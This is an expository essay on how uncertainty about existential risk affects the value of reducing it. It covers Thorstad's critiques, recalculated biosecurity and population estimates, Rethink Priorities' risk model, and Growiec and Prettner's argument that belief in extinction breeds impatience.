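The reader compared this to forecasting a basketball season. If a team seems likely to win 30% of its games but wins more than half, it was probably better than people thought rather than just lucky. A forecast that treats each game as an independent 30% chance ignores this possibility. In one NBA season, 3 of the 30 teams had win totals that such a model had given less than one chance in a thousand.

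Suppose the risk is either 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century, with even odds. The probability that the higher figure is correct, given that humanity has survived *n* centuries, is

0.8ⁿ/(0.8ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ).

After ten centuries this is 9.7%. The expected risk in the next century is then 9.7% of 20%, plus a negligible amount from the other possibility, or about 2%.

| Centuries survived | Probability that the risk is 20% | Risk to expect in the next century | Chance of surviving this long | The same chance if the risk were known to be 10% |
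|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% | 66% | 59% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 2.0% | 55% | 35% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.24% | 50% | 12% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.5% |

This is the same calculation as Weitzman's. In the proof, the weight of each candidate rate at any given time is its starting probability multiplied by its discount factor, divided by the sum of these products for all candidates. When the discount factor is a chance of survival, that weight is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to the candidate given that humanity has survived until then. The uncertainty greatly lengthens humanity's expected future, which is about 5,000 centuries in this example, compared with nine if the risk were known to be 10%.

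In the example, however, the true risk stays constant over time whichever hypothesis is correct, and only the survivors' estimate of it falls. There is also a 45% chance that nobody will be alive after ten centuries to make a new estimate.

Past survival is weaker evidence about future risk if the risk keeps changing. For that reason, a comment on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* warns against using this kind of model over long periods. A thousand years without a catastrophe would be good evidence about the dangers people faced during those years, but poor evidence about the danger from a newly invented weapon.

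### A long expected future with little to gain

Suppose someone with these even odds can remove a tenth of this century's risk. Under both hypotheses, risk is constant across centuries, and in the constant-risk model such a cut is worth 0.1*v, or ten years of civilization, at any level of risk. The cut is therefore worth the same even if we don't know which hypothesis is true. The possibility of a very low risk makes the expected future hundreds of times longer but doesn't increase the value of the cut.

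Multiplying the average risk by the average value of survival makes mitigation look 500 times more valuable than it is. The average risk this century is 10%, and the average value of survival is about 5,000*v*, halfway between 5*v* at a risk of 20% and 10,000*v* at 0.01%. On these averages, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth 50*v*. But the average risk comes almost entirely from the possibility in which the future is short, while the average value of survival comes almost entirely from the possibility in which there is hardly any risk to remove. A commenter on Thorstad's post described the error as borrowing the risk reduction from permanently vulnerable worlds and the long future from permanently invulnerable ones.

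Weitzman's result is therefore not enough to defend the astronomical value thesis. The possibility that long-run risk is tiny makes the expected loss from extinction far greater, but it does not make a proportional cut in this century's risk more valuable unless the risk might be high now and low later.

### Giving some credence to a lasting fall

A small credence in such a fall is enough to make a difference. Suppose the risk this century is 20%. Someone is 99% confident that it will stay there, and gives the remaining 1% to a permanent fall to 0.01% after this century. If the fall happens, survival is worth 10,000*v*, and by the formula *f* × *r*₁ × *F* removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000*v*, or 200*v*. The expected value of the cut is

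0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 200*v* ≈ 2.1*v*,

or 21 times its value without the fall. With a credence *c* in a fall from *r*₁ to *r*₂, the general formula is

V[X] = *fv* × [1 + *c*(*r*₁/*r*₂ − 1)].

The next table applies this formula to two levels of later risk. The lower level, one in a million per century, is an estimate by a commenter on *The discount rate is not zero*, who compared it to the chance of encountering an alien civilization.

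| Credence in a lasting fall after this century | Later risk of 0.01% per century | Later risk of one in a million per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.3*v* | 20*v* |
| 1% | 2.1*v* | 200*v* |
| 10% | 20*v* | 2,000*v* |
| 50% | 100*v* | 10,000*v* |

Shulman's argument does well by this standard because it concerns a danger that fades once humanity survives it. But its strength comes much more from the reasons for expecting safety than from Weitzman's theorem.

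Weitzman's averaging still matters when only the later risk is uncertain. Someone might put this century's risk at 20% and give a 90% chance to a later risk of 20%, a 9% chance to 1%, and a 1% chance to 0.01%. Surviving this century is then worth 113.5*v* on average, of which 100*v* comes from the 1% chance that the later risk is 0.01%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 2.3*v*. Averaging the later risks first would give a later risk of 18% and a value of only 0.11*v* for the same reduction.

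### Rendall's reasons for expecting a fall

A week after the post on space settlement, Rendall published a broader reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. It distinguishes dangers that last as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from dangers that arise during a transition, an idea Rendall credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive that period, they may not face the same danger again every century. Rendall allows that some risk could persist unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over its competitors.

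Rendall gives a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development. If existential risk then falls from 20% to 0.01% per century after this one, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth between 10*v* and 20*v*. When a reader asked why the chance should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that it was a subjective judgement, but felt fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

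Rendall also argues that some suspected dangers may not exist. Superintelligent AI, for instance, may turn out to be impossible. That possibility is a good reason to expect a longer future, but it lowers the value of protection. Suppose that if such AI is possible, the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% afterwards, and that if it is impossible, the risk is 0.01% throughout. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 200*v* in the first case and 0.1*v* in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected value is about 100*v*, half what it would be if the danger were certain to be real.

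Rendall also argues that most catastrophes would leave survivors. A very long human future might follow a nuclear war that destroyed civilization, so the chance of such a war is a poor reason to discount that future as if nobody would be there. People might still do a lot to make it better or worse. This supports concern for the distant future, though not necessarily the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value.

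### When the size of the cut is fixed

Uncertainty has a different effect on reductions measured in percentage points. Consider the same even odds between a risk of 20% in every century and a risk of 0.01% in every century. Removing 0.01 percentage points from this century's risk is worth 0.0005*v*, or 18 days, if the risk is 20%. If the risk is 0.01%, the same cut removes all of it and is worth a full century. The average is about 50 years, a thousand times what someone certain of the 20% risk would expect. Because the cut is the same size under both hypotheses, it is correct to multiply it by the average value of survival.

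Few general efforts to reduce risk would work like this, removing one part in 2,000 of the danger in one case and all of it in the other. But people sometimes know the size of a particular danger much better than the size of the rest. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this century. If all other risks together are certain to total 20% per century, deflecting the asteroid is worth about two weeks of civilization, but if they are equally likely to total 20% or 0.01%, it is worth about 50 years. Rendall's claim that addressing any particular risk is more valuable when the background rate is low holds in cases like this.

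The distinction doesn't matter if everyone agrees that the present risk is 20%. A 1% credence that the risk will fall to 0.01% then again multiplies the value of removing 0.1 percentage points of present risk by 21, from 0.005*v* to 0.105*v*.

### Thorstad's answers

A reader of the 2022 forum post asked what would follow from a small chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true. Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance would give existential risk reduction astronomical value on many assumptions. As the table suggests, a fall in risk is not enough to produce such value by itself, but it can be enough if the value of future centuries also grows. If risk fell to 0.01% per century and future centuries were worth a million *v* each, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 200 million *v*. A one-in-a-million credence in that combination would still contribute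 200*v* to the expected value.

One of Thorstad's answers was that risk might rise again as new technologies and reckless leaders appeared. If risk fell from 20% to 0.01% after this century but returned to 20% for one century in every fifty, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 5*v*, compared with 200*v* if risk stayed at 0.01%. A 1% credence in the scenario with periodic returns to 20% would raise the expected value of that reduction only from 0.1*v* to 0.15*v*.

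Thorstad also demands positive evidence here, since few quantities in nature rise, soon drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever. Without a specific reason to expect such a fall, he would give it a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

The other answer is a general strategy Thorstad calls "shedding zeroes", which combines several moderate objections to longtermism. Critics often look for a single decisive objection instead, which then has to be implausibly strong. Someone who starts out thinking that the best longtermist projects are 10¹⁵ times better than their rivals might give the time of perils hypothesis a credence of 10⁻⁵, which reduces the factor to 10¹⁰. Doubts about the right moral theory and the chance that the future will be bad might each remove another zero.

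This works best when the doubts are independent. If the same development would settle several of them, multiplying their probabilities together lowers the estimate too much. For example, a civilization stable enough to keep its risk very low for a million years might also be more likely than most to treat its members well. Doubts about the fall in risk also cannot reduce the value of the cut below 0.1*v*, its value in the constant-risk model.

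### The dispute over 1%

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, revived the argument in December 2025 in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The post allows only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring its risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that averting a catastrophe now would let humanity reach that state before something else killed it. Together these doubts cut the value of prevention by a factor of 100, which is trivial next to estimates of up to 10⁵² future people. The probability of an enormous future would have to shrink in proportion to its size to cancel its value, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason to be confident that it does.

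The structure is sound because both 10% figures concern the same history, in which people escape a present danger and then reach safety. The second figure is easy to overlook, but preventing a catastrophe this decade achieves little if the same danger returns in the next. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* gave the extreme case of postponing the extinction of ten billion people by one second, which adds only 317 years of human life, however long the future might otherwise have been.

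A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post thought the case for preventing catastrophe had changed. It used to assume that technology was dangerous and that the future population would be large. In the commenter's view, it now also assumes a technology that can remove almost every other danger, and many people who worried about the original risks don't believe in such a technology.

Thorstad answered at the end of the month in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit" when someone assigns a striking claim a probability of about 1% without new evidence, then relies on the size of the stakes to make the claim important. Anyone can invent such claims, and Thorstad's example is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most detailed claims about the far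 future must have tiny probabilities, because they compete with one another and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one.

The post splits the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad doubts that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻⁵. But a pessimist already accepts the first claim, so only the other three should lower the probability.

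Thorstad also thinks repeated use of the gambit weakens the usual defense against the charge of fanaticism. Some theorists would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Condorcet put it at about 10⁻⁵, Émile Borel at 10⁻⁶, and Bradley Monton at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill have suggested that a billion dollars of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. If securing the long future also requires a lasting fall in risk, and the probability of such a fall is 1%, the chance of securing it drops to 10⁻⁷. That is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but still 200 million times Monton's, so it would take many more doubts to bring the chance below his.

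The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Reflective Altruism quotes as one of the main users of the gambit, replied in the comments. He had already made an exception for cases in which an opposite possibility cancels the first one out, so the carols example did not surprise him. He mainly objected to where Thorstad places the burden of proof. Thorstad treats a lasting fall in risk as implausible until someone proves otherwise, but Chappell finds it just as implausible to be almost certain that no such fall will happen. He considers Shulman's case for stability reasonably plausible, and he notes that people insure against house fires even though they are unlikely.

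Chappell is right that neither side can declare its own starting point to be the default. The carols are a poor comparison, since people have a lasting motive to avoid extinction and no comparable motive to impose carols on everyone, though having a motive doesn't guarantee success. A 1% credence that risk will fall a long way is modest, but a 1% credence that it will fall 10,000-fold and never rise again is much bolder.

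Other people start from far higher probabilities of long-term survival. Rendall quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will or won't survive for a billion years. A participant in the forum thread *AGB's Quick takes* puts the chance of lasting that long at 50%, even if people never leave Earth. They could imagine being argued down to a quarter or an eighth, but would find each further halving much harder to accept.

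The most useful exchange about starting probabilities took place under Thorstad's original post. One commenter argued that any account of existential risk over time is surprising if the risk has already jumped from very low to very high. It might stay high or fall again, and without further evidence neither seems overwhelmingly more likely. Most dangers to individuals also pass. A gunshot either kills its target or misses, and an infection usually ends in death or recovery, but few people face a one in four chance of dying in period after period.

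Another commenter replied that many simple patterns make lasting danger more likely. The risk might keep climbing, rise and fall in long cycles, or change so rarely that the present level is likely to persist. The first commenter admitted overlooking the cycles, and granted that such reasoning might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence against a lasting fall, but no more. At those confidence levels, in the example where risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century, removing a tenth of the present risk would be worth between 30 and 2,000 years of civilization.

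## Recalculating published estimates, from 2023 on

Most of the examples so far concern hypothetical actions, such as removing a tenth of this century's risk. Bostrom and others had published estimates of what reducing existential risk would achieve, but several of these ignored the chance that something else would destroy humanity later. In the working paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recalculated such estimates with that chance included. The figures below come from the working paper, and the final version appeared in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024).

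### A small cut over a billion years

In one of Bostrom's calculations, a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this risk is cumulative: it is the chance of a catastrophe at any time in those ten million centuries.

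At a risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting ten million centuries is a decimal point followed by nearly a million zeros. Bostrom's reduction requires that chance to be at least one in 100 million, which means an average risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). A 1% chance requires an average risk below about one in two million per century, and a 50% chance requires one below about one in 14 million. Thorstad concludes that the reduction is much larger than it looks, because risk per century would have to fall to about a hundred-thousandth of the level that many longtermists estimate today.

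That conclusion is right if the action itself has to bring about the whole fall in risk. In a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord objected that it doesn't. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and will be one in 2.2 million in every later century, whatever anyone does now. If humanity survives this century, it has a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years. Raising the chance of survival this century from 80% to 80.0001% therefore achieves Bostrom's reduction.

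Ord thinks Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk will fall far enough for humanity to last a billion more years, and he thinks the real chance is much higher. He cites the nautilus, which has been around for some 500 million years, as a precedent, but nautiluses have never faced risks from technology they created. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives assumes the billion years, so it needs to be multiplied by the chance that humanity gets them if it survives this century. The result is 50 million lives if that chance is even, but only 100 lives if it is one in a million. To match the value Bostrom gives his reduction, an action would have to lower this century's risk by two millionths of a percentage point in the first case and by a full percentage point in the second.

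Thorstad also points out that a low cumulative risk depends on the cooperation of very many generations. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all for the average to be one in a million. Ord, who liked this part of the paper, has proposed a constitution for humanity that would hold each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. The arithmetic makes a single reckless generation look worse than it is, though, since a one-in-ten risk lowers humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by only a tenth. It would take repeated recklessness to rule out lasting that long.

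### What $250 billion of biosecurity buys

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by making extinction from disease less likely. They assumed that $250 billion would bring the world's health systems up to international standards for a century, and that this would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its level. Their formula for the cost per life-year is

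*C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the cost, *N* is the number of extinction-level events to expect in the century, *L* is the number of life-years each would destroy, and *R* is the 1% reduction. They set *L* at 10¹⁶, or ten billion people living for a million years.

They estimated *N* in three ways. The first used the 2008 Oxford survey, which gave 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. For the second, they started from the annual chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic, 0.016% to 0.8%, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". For the third, they extended the statistical pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to attacks that kill more than five billion people.

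The formula multiplies one century's risk by a million years of future life, so it assumes that nothing else will cut that future short. Thorstad changes only *F* in the general formula *f* × *r*₁ × *F*. If the total risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth 5 centuries instead of 10,000, and saving a life-year costs 2,000 times the original estimate. If the total risk is 1%, survival is worth 100 centuries and the cost is 100 times the original estimate.

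| Basis for the biological risk | Original cost per life-year | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $3,100 to $160,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| Past wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

(Thorstad's own table starts the survey range at 0.5% instead of 0.05%, so its highest revised costs in that row are a tenth of these. It also has $13 where this one has $25, which would require a biological risk of 2% within a total of 1%.)

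At a total risk of 20%, $250 billion buys about five weeks of civilization even under the highest survey estimate. Thorstad compares the revised costs with a benchmark of about $100 per life-year, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's figures for the best global health programs. Every figure in the last column is worse than that. At a total risk of 1%, the program beats the benchmark if the biological risk is above 0.25%, and only the survey range includes values that high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also expect the same money to prevent about a fifth of deaths from ordinary outbreaks by improving health systems, but neither calculation includes this benefit.

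Thorstad reaches these figures in two steps, first supposing that the 1% cut lasts forever and then limiting it to one century. With a permanent cut, a total risk of 20% raises the cost 400-fold, but a total risk of 1% leaves it almost unchanged. At 1%, the future is a hundred times shorter than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, but the protection covers about a hundred centuries instead of one. Their $250 billion pays for only one century of protection, however, so the larger correction from the second step is the fair one.

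Millett and Snyder-Beattie had also published estimates for policymakers who care mostly about the near future. These discounted later benefits by 1% to 5% a year, whereas a 20% risk per century amounts to a discount of only 0.22% a year. At 1%, their survey estimate was $770 to $30,000 per life-year. They noted that health services in rich countries commonly accept costs of up to $100,000 per life-year. A program can therefore fail Thorstad's benchmark and still look like a reasonable purchase for a government.

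They mainly compared this with ordinary biosecurity, where preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands of people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. They found that preventing extinction was at least 100 times more cost-effective. At a total risk of 20%, preventing extinction is still more cost-effective under the estimates based on the survey and the record of past wars, but no longer reliably so under the laboratory estimate.

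### Estimates of how many people are still to come

The same correction reduces the population figures used in many arguments for the astronomical value thesis. The next table gives the expected number of future lives for five published estimates, three of them from Greaves and MacAskill.

| Estimate | Published figure | At 20% risk per century | Reduction | At 0.1% risk per century | Reduction |
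|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 4 billion | 2.5 million-fold | 1 trillion | 10,000-fold |
| MacAskill, Earth only | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 40 billion | 1.25 million-fold | 10 trillion | 5,000-fold |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 40 billion | 2,500-fold | 10 trillion | 10-fold |
| Greaves and MacAskill, solar system | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 25 million-fold | 10²² | 100,000-fold |
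| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 25 billion-fold | 10²⁸ | 100 million-fold |

The pessimist's values in the last two rows are far too high, because Thorstad spreads each population evenly over time, as if people already filled the galaxy. If filling it took 100,000 years, their chance of surviving that long at a risk of 20% per century would be about one in 10⁹⁷.

Thorstad's remaining "mistake" is the assumption in the published figures that people will fill whatever space they have. Demographers expect the population to peak this century and then decline. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any existential risk. Ord defended the published approach as a rough guide that is probably better than projecting present trends over millions of years.

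### Which corrections hold for everyone

Ord also disputed the word "mistake" in Thorstad's title. The title alludes to a chapter by the philosopher Derek Parfit about errors in moral reasoning, but Thorstad's complaints concern forecasts of risk and population. Ord thought the original forecasts were less misleading than Thorstad's replacements.

Some of the corrections hold whatever one believes about future risk. If the money pays for a century of protection, the benefit should be that century's reduction in risk multiplied by the expected future, not the longest possible one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated *N* and *L* separately, although a world with a high risk of engineered plague probably has a shorter future. Multiplying the two averages overstates the benefit, as does multiplying the average risk by the average value of survival. Thorstad mentions this problem only in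 a footnote. In the discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord found it more intriguing than the background-risk objection and wished Thorstad had developed it.

The correction factor for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate is 10,000 times the risk per century after this one, so it is 2,000 if that risk is 20%, 100 if it is 1%, and 1 if it is 0.01%. Their original figures are therefore about right for someone who expects the risk to fall to 0.01% after this century. Someone who gives that a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, would need to multiply the original cost figures by about ten. The survey estimate then comes to between $1.25 and $50 per life-year, which is better than GiveWell's benchmark.

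Ord made a similar point with the nautilus. A one in 400 chance of lasting 500 million years adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future, which is more than the million that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. This argument holds only if the chance is still one in 400 in a world where the biological risk is as high as they estimated. Ord called it "more contentious" to assume that the risk stays high, and someone replied asking why, calling this the heart of the disagreement. Ord suspected that a better criticism would accept the averages but question whether people should act on them when they depend so heavily on a few extremely long futures.

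Bentham's Bulldog replies that such corrections are trivial next to 10⁵² future lives. This works for someone who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of reaching safety, but the Milky Way example shows that it fails for someone convinced that the risk will stay at 20% per century. The post adds that a civilization certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years could still create enormous value first, perhaps as happy digital minds. But at a 20% risk, humanity has about one chance in five billion of lasting that long, so most of this value would have to arrive within a few centuries, as it would with an early plateau.

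### Twenty scenarios instead of one

Thorstad suspected that if people had overlooked three important factors, they had probably overlooked others. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* introduces a model that varies several assumptions at once. Arvo Muñoz Morán built the model in 2023, extending the work of Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad. It runs in years instead of centuries, and an action's protection can last any number of years. The user chooses a risk and a value for each year, and the model compares the expected value of the future with and without the action.

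In one example, existential risk is 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that. Muñoz Morán finds that halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the present world if the universe ends after 10,000 years. Without that cut-off, the value would be about 45 years, so the cut-off matters more than the report suggests.

The main results combine four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. Risk may stay constant, decline gradually, follow the time of perils hypothesis, or return in a second dangerous period after a calm one. Muñoz Morán calls the dangerous periods "great filters", a term from the economist Robin Hanson. The table shows the value of reducing existing risk by one ten-thousandth for five years, measured in time at the world's present value.

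| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 hours | 1 day | 9 days | 4 months | 180 years |
| Gradual decline | 5 hours | 1 day | 12 days | 7 months | 203 years |
| One dangerous period | 3.2 days | 11 months | 182 years | 54,600 years | 8,620 years |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 9 months | 147 years | 44,100 years | 6,990 years |

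Growth and a fall in risk raise the value far more together than separately. Compared with the top left cell, ending the danger multiplies the value by 18, and cubic growth multiplies it by about 680. If the effects were independent, together they would multiply it by about 12,000. The actual figure is 110 million, because people benefit from cubic growth only if they survive long enough. The report's text puts cubic growth under the time of perils at 11 million times the value of the constant case, but its table implies about six million. The effect of logistic growth depends much less on the risk because value rises sharply early on.

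A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, which is roughly the chance that it kills everyone. A gradual decline hardly helps at the report's settings because the risk stays high for too long.

### How long protection lasts

Muñoz Morán calls the length of an action's effect its persistence. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years, until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. With one dangerous century and constant value, the same small cut in risk is worth 16 hours if it lasts one year, 32 days if it lasts 50, and 76 days if it lasts 500. Later years add less because most of the danger is over after a century. If a second dangerous period is coming, protection that lasts 2,000 years is worth 139 days instead of 114, because it covers that period too.

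Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of mitigation usually last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else may take the same step a little later. If someone else would have acted four years later, the first action may have added only four years of protection. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' forum version of the report, one reader suggested benign AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets as exceptions. Muñoz Morán replied that even if these would reduce risk for a very long time, a single project is unlikely to bring them much closer.

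### The risk that never goes away

Another commenter attributed much of the outcome to one default setting. After the dangerous period, the model keeps the risk at 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, forever. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is about one in 10⁴³, which the commenter said "basically amounts to assuming" that a long-lived advanced civilization is impossible. Muñoz Morán agreed that readers should not rely on the defaults and had no strong intuition about the right figure.

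If the later risk were one in a million per century, the five-year cut in the table would be worth about 89 years with constant value, instead of three days. With cubic growth, if it could continue for that long, the lower later risk would multiply the value of the cut by about 10¹⁶. The value of mitigation is finite in all 20 scenarios because risk never falls below a lasting minimum. Muñoz Morán proves that this value is finite for these patterns of growth as long as risk doesn't approach zero, but the proof doesn't cover risk that keeps falling towards zero or value that grows exponentially without limit.

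The commenter proposed treating the risk as constant but unknown, with every level from 0% to 100% per century equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 1/(*n* + 1). The sum of these chances, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit, so humanity's expected future is infinite, even though humanity has only an even chance of surviving the first century. But as with any constant risk, reducing the risk by a given proportion for this century alone is worth no more than in Ord's model.

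Careful estimates for actual projects remain scarce. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post complained that virtually no serious expected-value calculation for a longtermist project handles these complications well. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, which compares spending on existential risk with spending on other causes, avoids some of them with a cut-off. According to *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, the model counts no effects of existential risk work after the year 3023. This thousand-year limit removes only about a tenth of the value of surviving this century for someone who expects a constant 20% risk per century, but 99.9% of it for someone who expects 0.01%.

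## Does believing in extinction risk weaken the will to prevent it?

Thorstad's argument was about the value of mitigation, but people may not invest in mitigation even if it is valuable. Those who accept that the danger is real might respond by living for today. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that this is likely, because acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and impatient people invest less in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation of why humanity does too little about climate change, pandemics and advanced AI.

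### Why births make up for ordinary deaths

In Growiec and Prettner's model, every person has a constant probability *m* of dying from ordinary causes in each period, taken here to be a year, whatever their age. Humanity has a constant probability *M* of dying out in each period, and the birth rate *b* is also constant. Growiec and Prettner assume that people discount future consumption only because they or their descendants may not be there to enjoy it. The discount factor is the share of its value that a benefit keeps if it arrives a year later.

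A selfish person has to survive both dangers to enjoy next year's consumption, so the factor is (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). It makes no difference to this person whether a heart attack kills them alone or an asteroid kills everyone.

Someone who cares equally about every present and future member of their family line also has to allow for births. Each year the family loses a share *m* of its members and then grows by a share *b*, so the factor becomes (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). If births replace deaths, (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) equals one, so the factor is just 1 − *M*. A social planner who adds up everyone's welfare arrives at the same factor in the long run.

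The table applies these formulas to an ordinary death rate of 1.25% a year (a life expectancy of about 80 years) and an extinction risk of 0.22% a year (20% a century).

| Whose welfare counts | Discount factor | Factor with a constant population | Discount rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) | 1.47% |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*)ᵅ | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)¹⁻ᵅ | 0.85% |
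| A family line | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) | 1 − *M* | 0.22% |
| Everyone (social planner, long run) | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) | 1 − *M* | 0.22% |

The genetic lineage comes from Richard Dawkins's idea of the selfish gene. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so a birth only partly makes up for a death. The exponent α measures how much it makes up for, and the example sets it at one half.

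Births can make up for ordinary deaths because those deaths come one at a time. A family of a hundred that loses one member and gains another is as large as before. Extinction kills the whole family at once, including the children who would have continued it. Growiec and Prettner therefore say that people can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction.

This is true of the chance that anyone survives, but less clearly of the discount rate. In the formula, *b* can offset *M* as well. If the population grew by 0.22% a year, this would cancel the extinction risk in the example, and the family's discount rate would be zero. The family would still face the same chance of losing everyone, but its expected total welfare would not shrink from year to year. For someone who cares about average rather than total welfare, population growth doesn't offset the risk, because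 a larger family doesn't count for more.

The model also gives an odd result when the date of extinction is known. Until that date, people discount the future only for their own mortality, at the same rate whether extinction is ten years away or a thousand. Growiec and Prettner infer that the discount rate then doesn't account for extinction at all. But nobody would plant an orchard that will first bear fruit after extinction. The discount rate measures only how uncertain survival is, while people also care about how much time is left.

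The belief would add much impatience only in people who expect extinction soon. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year, and note that macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. Adding 0.22 points to either figure would reduce the present value of a benefit due in 30 years by about 6%. An even chance of extinction within ten years amounts to 6.7% a year, which would reduce the value of the same benefit by seven-eighths.

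### From impatience to less prevention

Growiec and Prettner then reason that prevention is an investment, so more impatient people will be harder to persuade to make it. If they neglect it, the risk rises, which makes them more impatient still. This spiral depends on the risk people believe in, which may differ from the true one. According to the paper, politicians currently act mostly as if *M* were about zero. Convincing them otherwise might not help, and could even backfire.

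The paper does not derive this last step. It calculates discount rates for a given *M*, and nobody in the model can spend anything to change *M*. Ng had already criticized treating the risk as beyond control. Working out the effect on prevention requires a model in which someone can choose how much to spend on changing *M*.

The next table does so in a simple way that goes beyond Growiec and Prettner's paper. It shows how much present consumption a measure is worth if it removes a tenth of the extinction risk, either for one year or permanently. It assumes that every year of consumption is equally good, the ordinary death rate is again 1.25%, and births replace deaths.

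| Extinction risk per year | Selfish person, one-year cut | Family line, one-year cut | Selfish person, permanent cut | Family line, permanent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 5 days | 37 days | 1.0 years | 50 years |
| 1% | 16 days | 37 days | 2.1 years | 11 years |
| 6.7% | 31 days | 37 days | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion holds for the family considering a permanent cut, because the cut loses nearly all its value as the risk rises. The selfish person considering a one-year cut values it more as *M* rises, because extinction becomes the most likely cause of their own death and removing a tenth of that risk does more to keep them alive. This person becomes both more impatient and more willing to pay for prevention. The family's valuation of a one-year cut stays the same, as in Ord's model.

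The answer depends on impatience, but also on whether the cut in risk is proportional or a fixed number of percentage points, and on whether the danger will last.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. The two economists suggest a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, or certain lines of safety research, as possible examples. The exception is broader than it may appear, since people have little reason to fund a measure they expect to fail, however patient they are. Suppose a measure would reduce the risk from 1% a year to 0.1%. Welfare a century from now counts for 37% of its value without the measure and 90% with it. A planner who judged the measure entirely at the old rate would miss most of its benefit. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025),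 by the same economists, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks.

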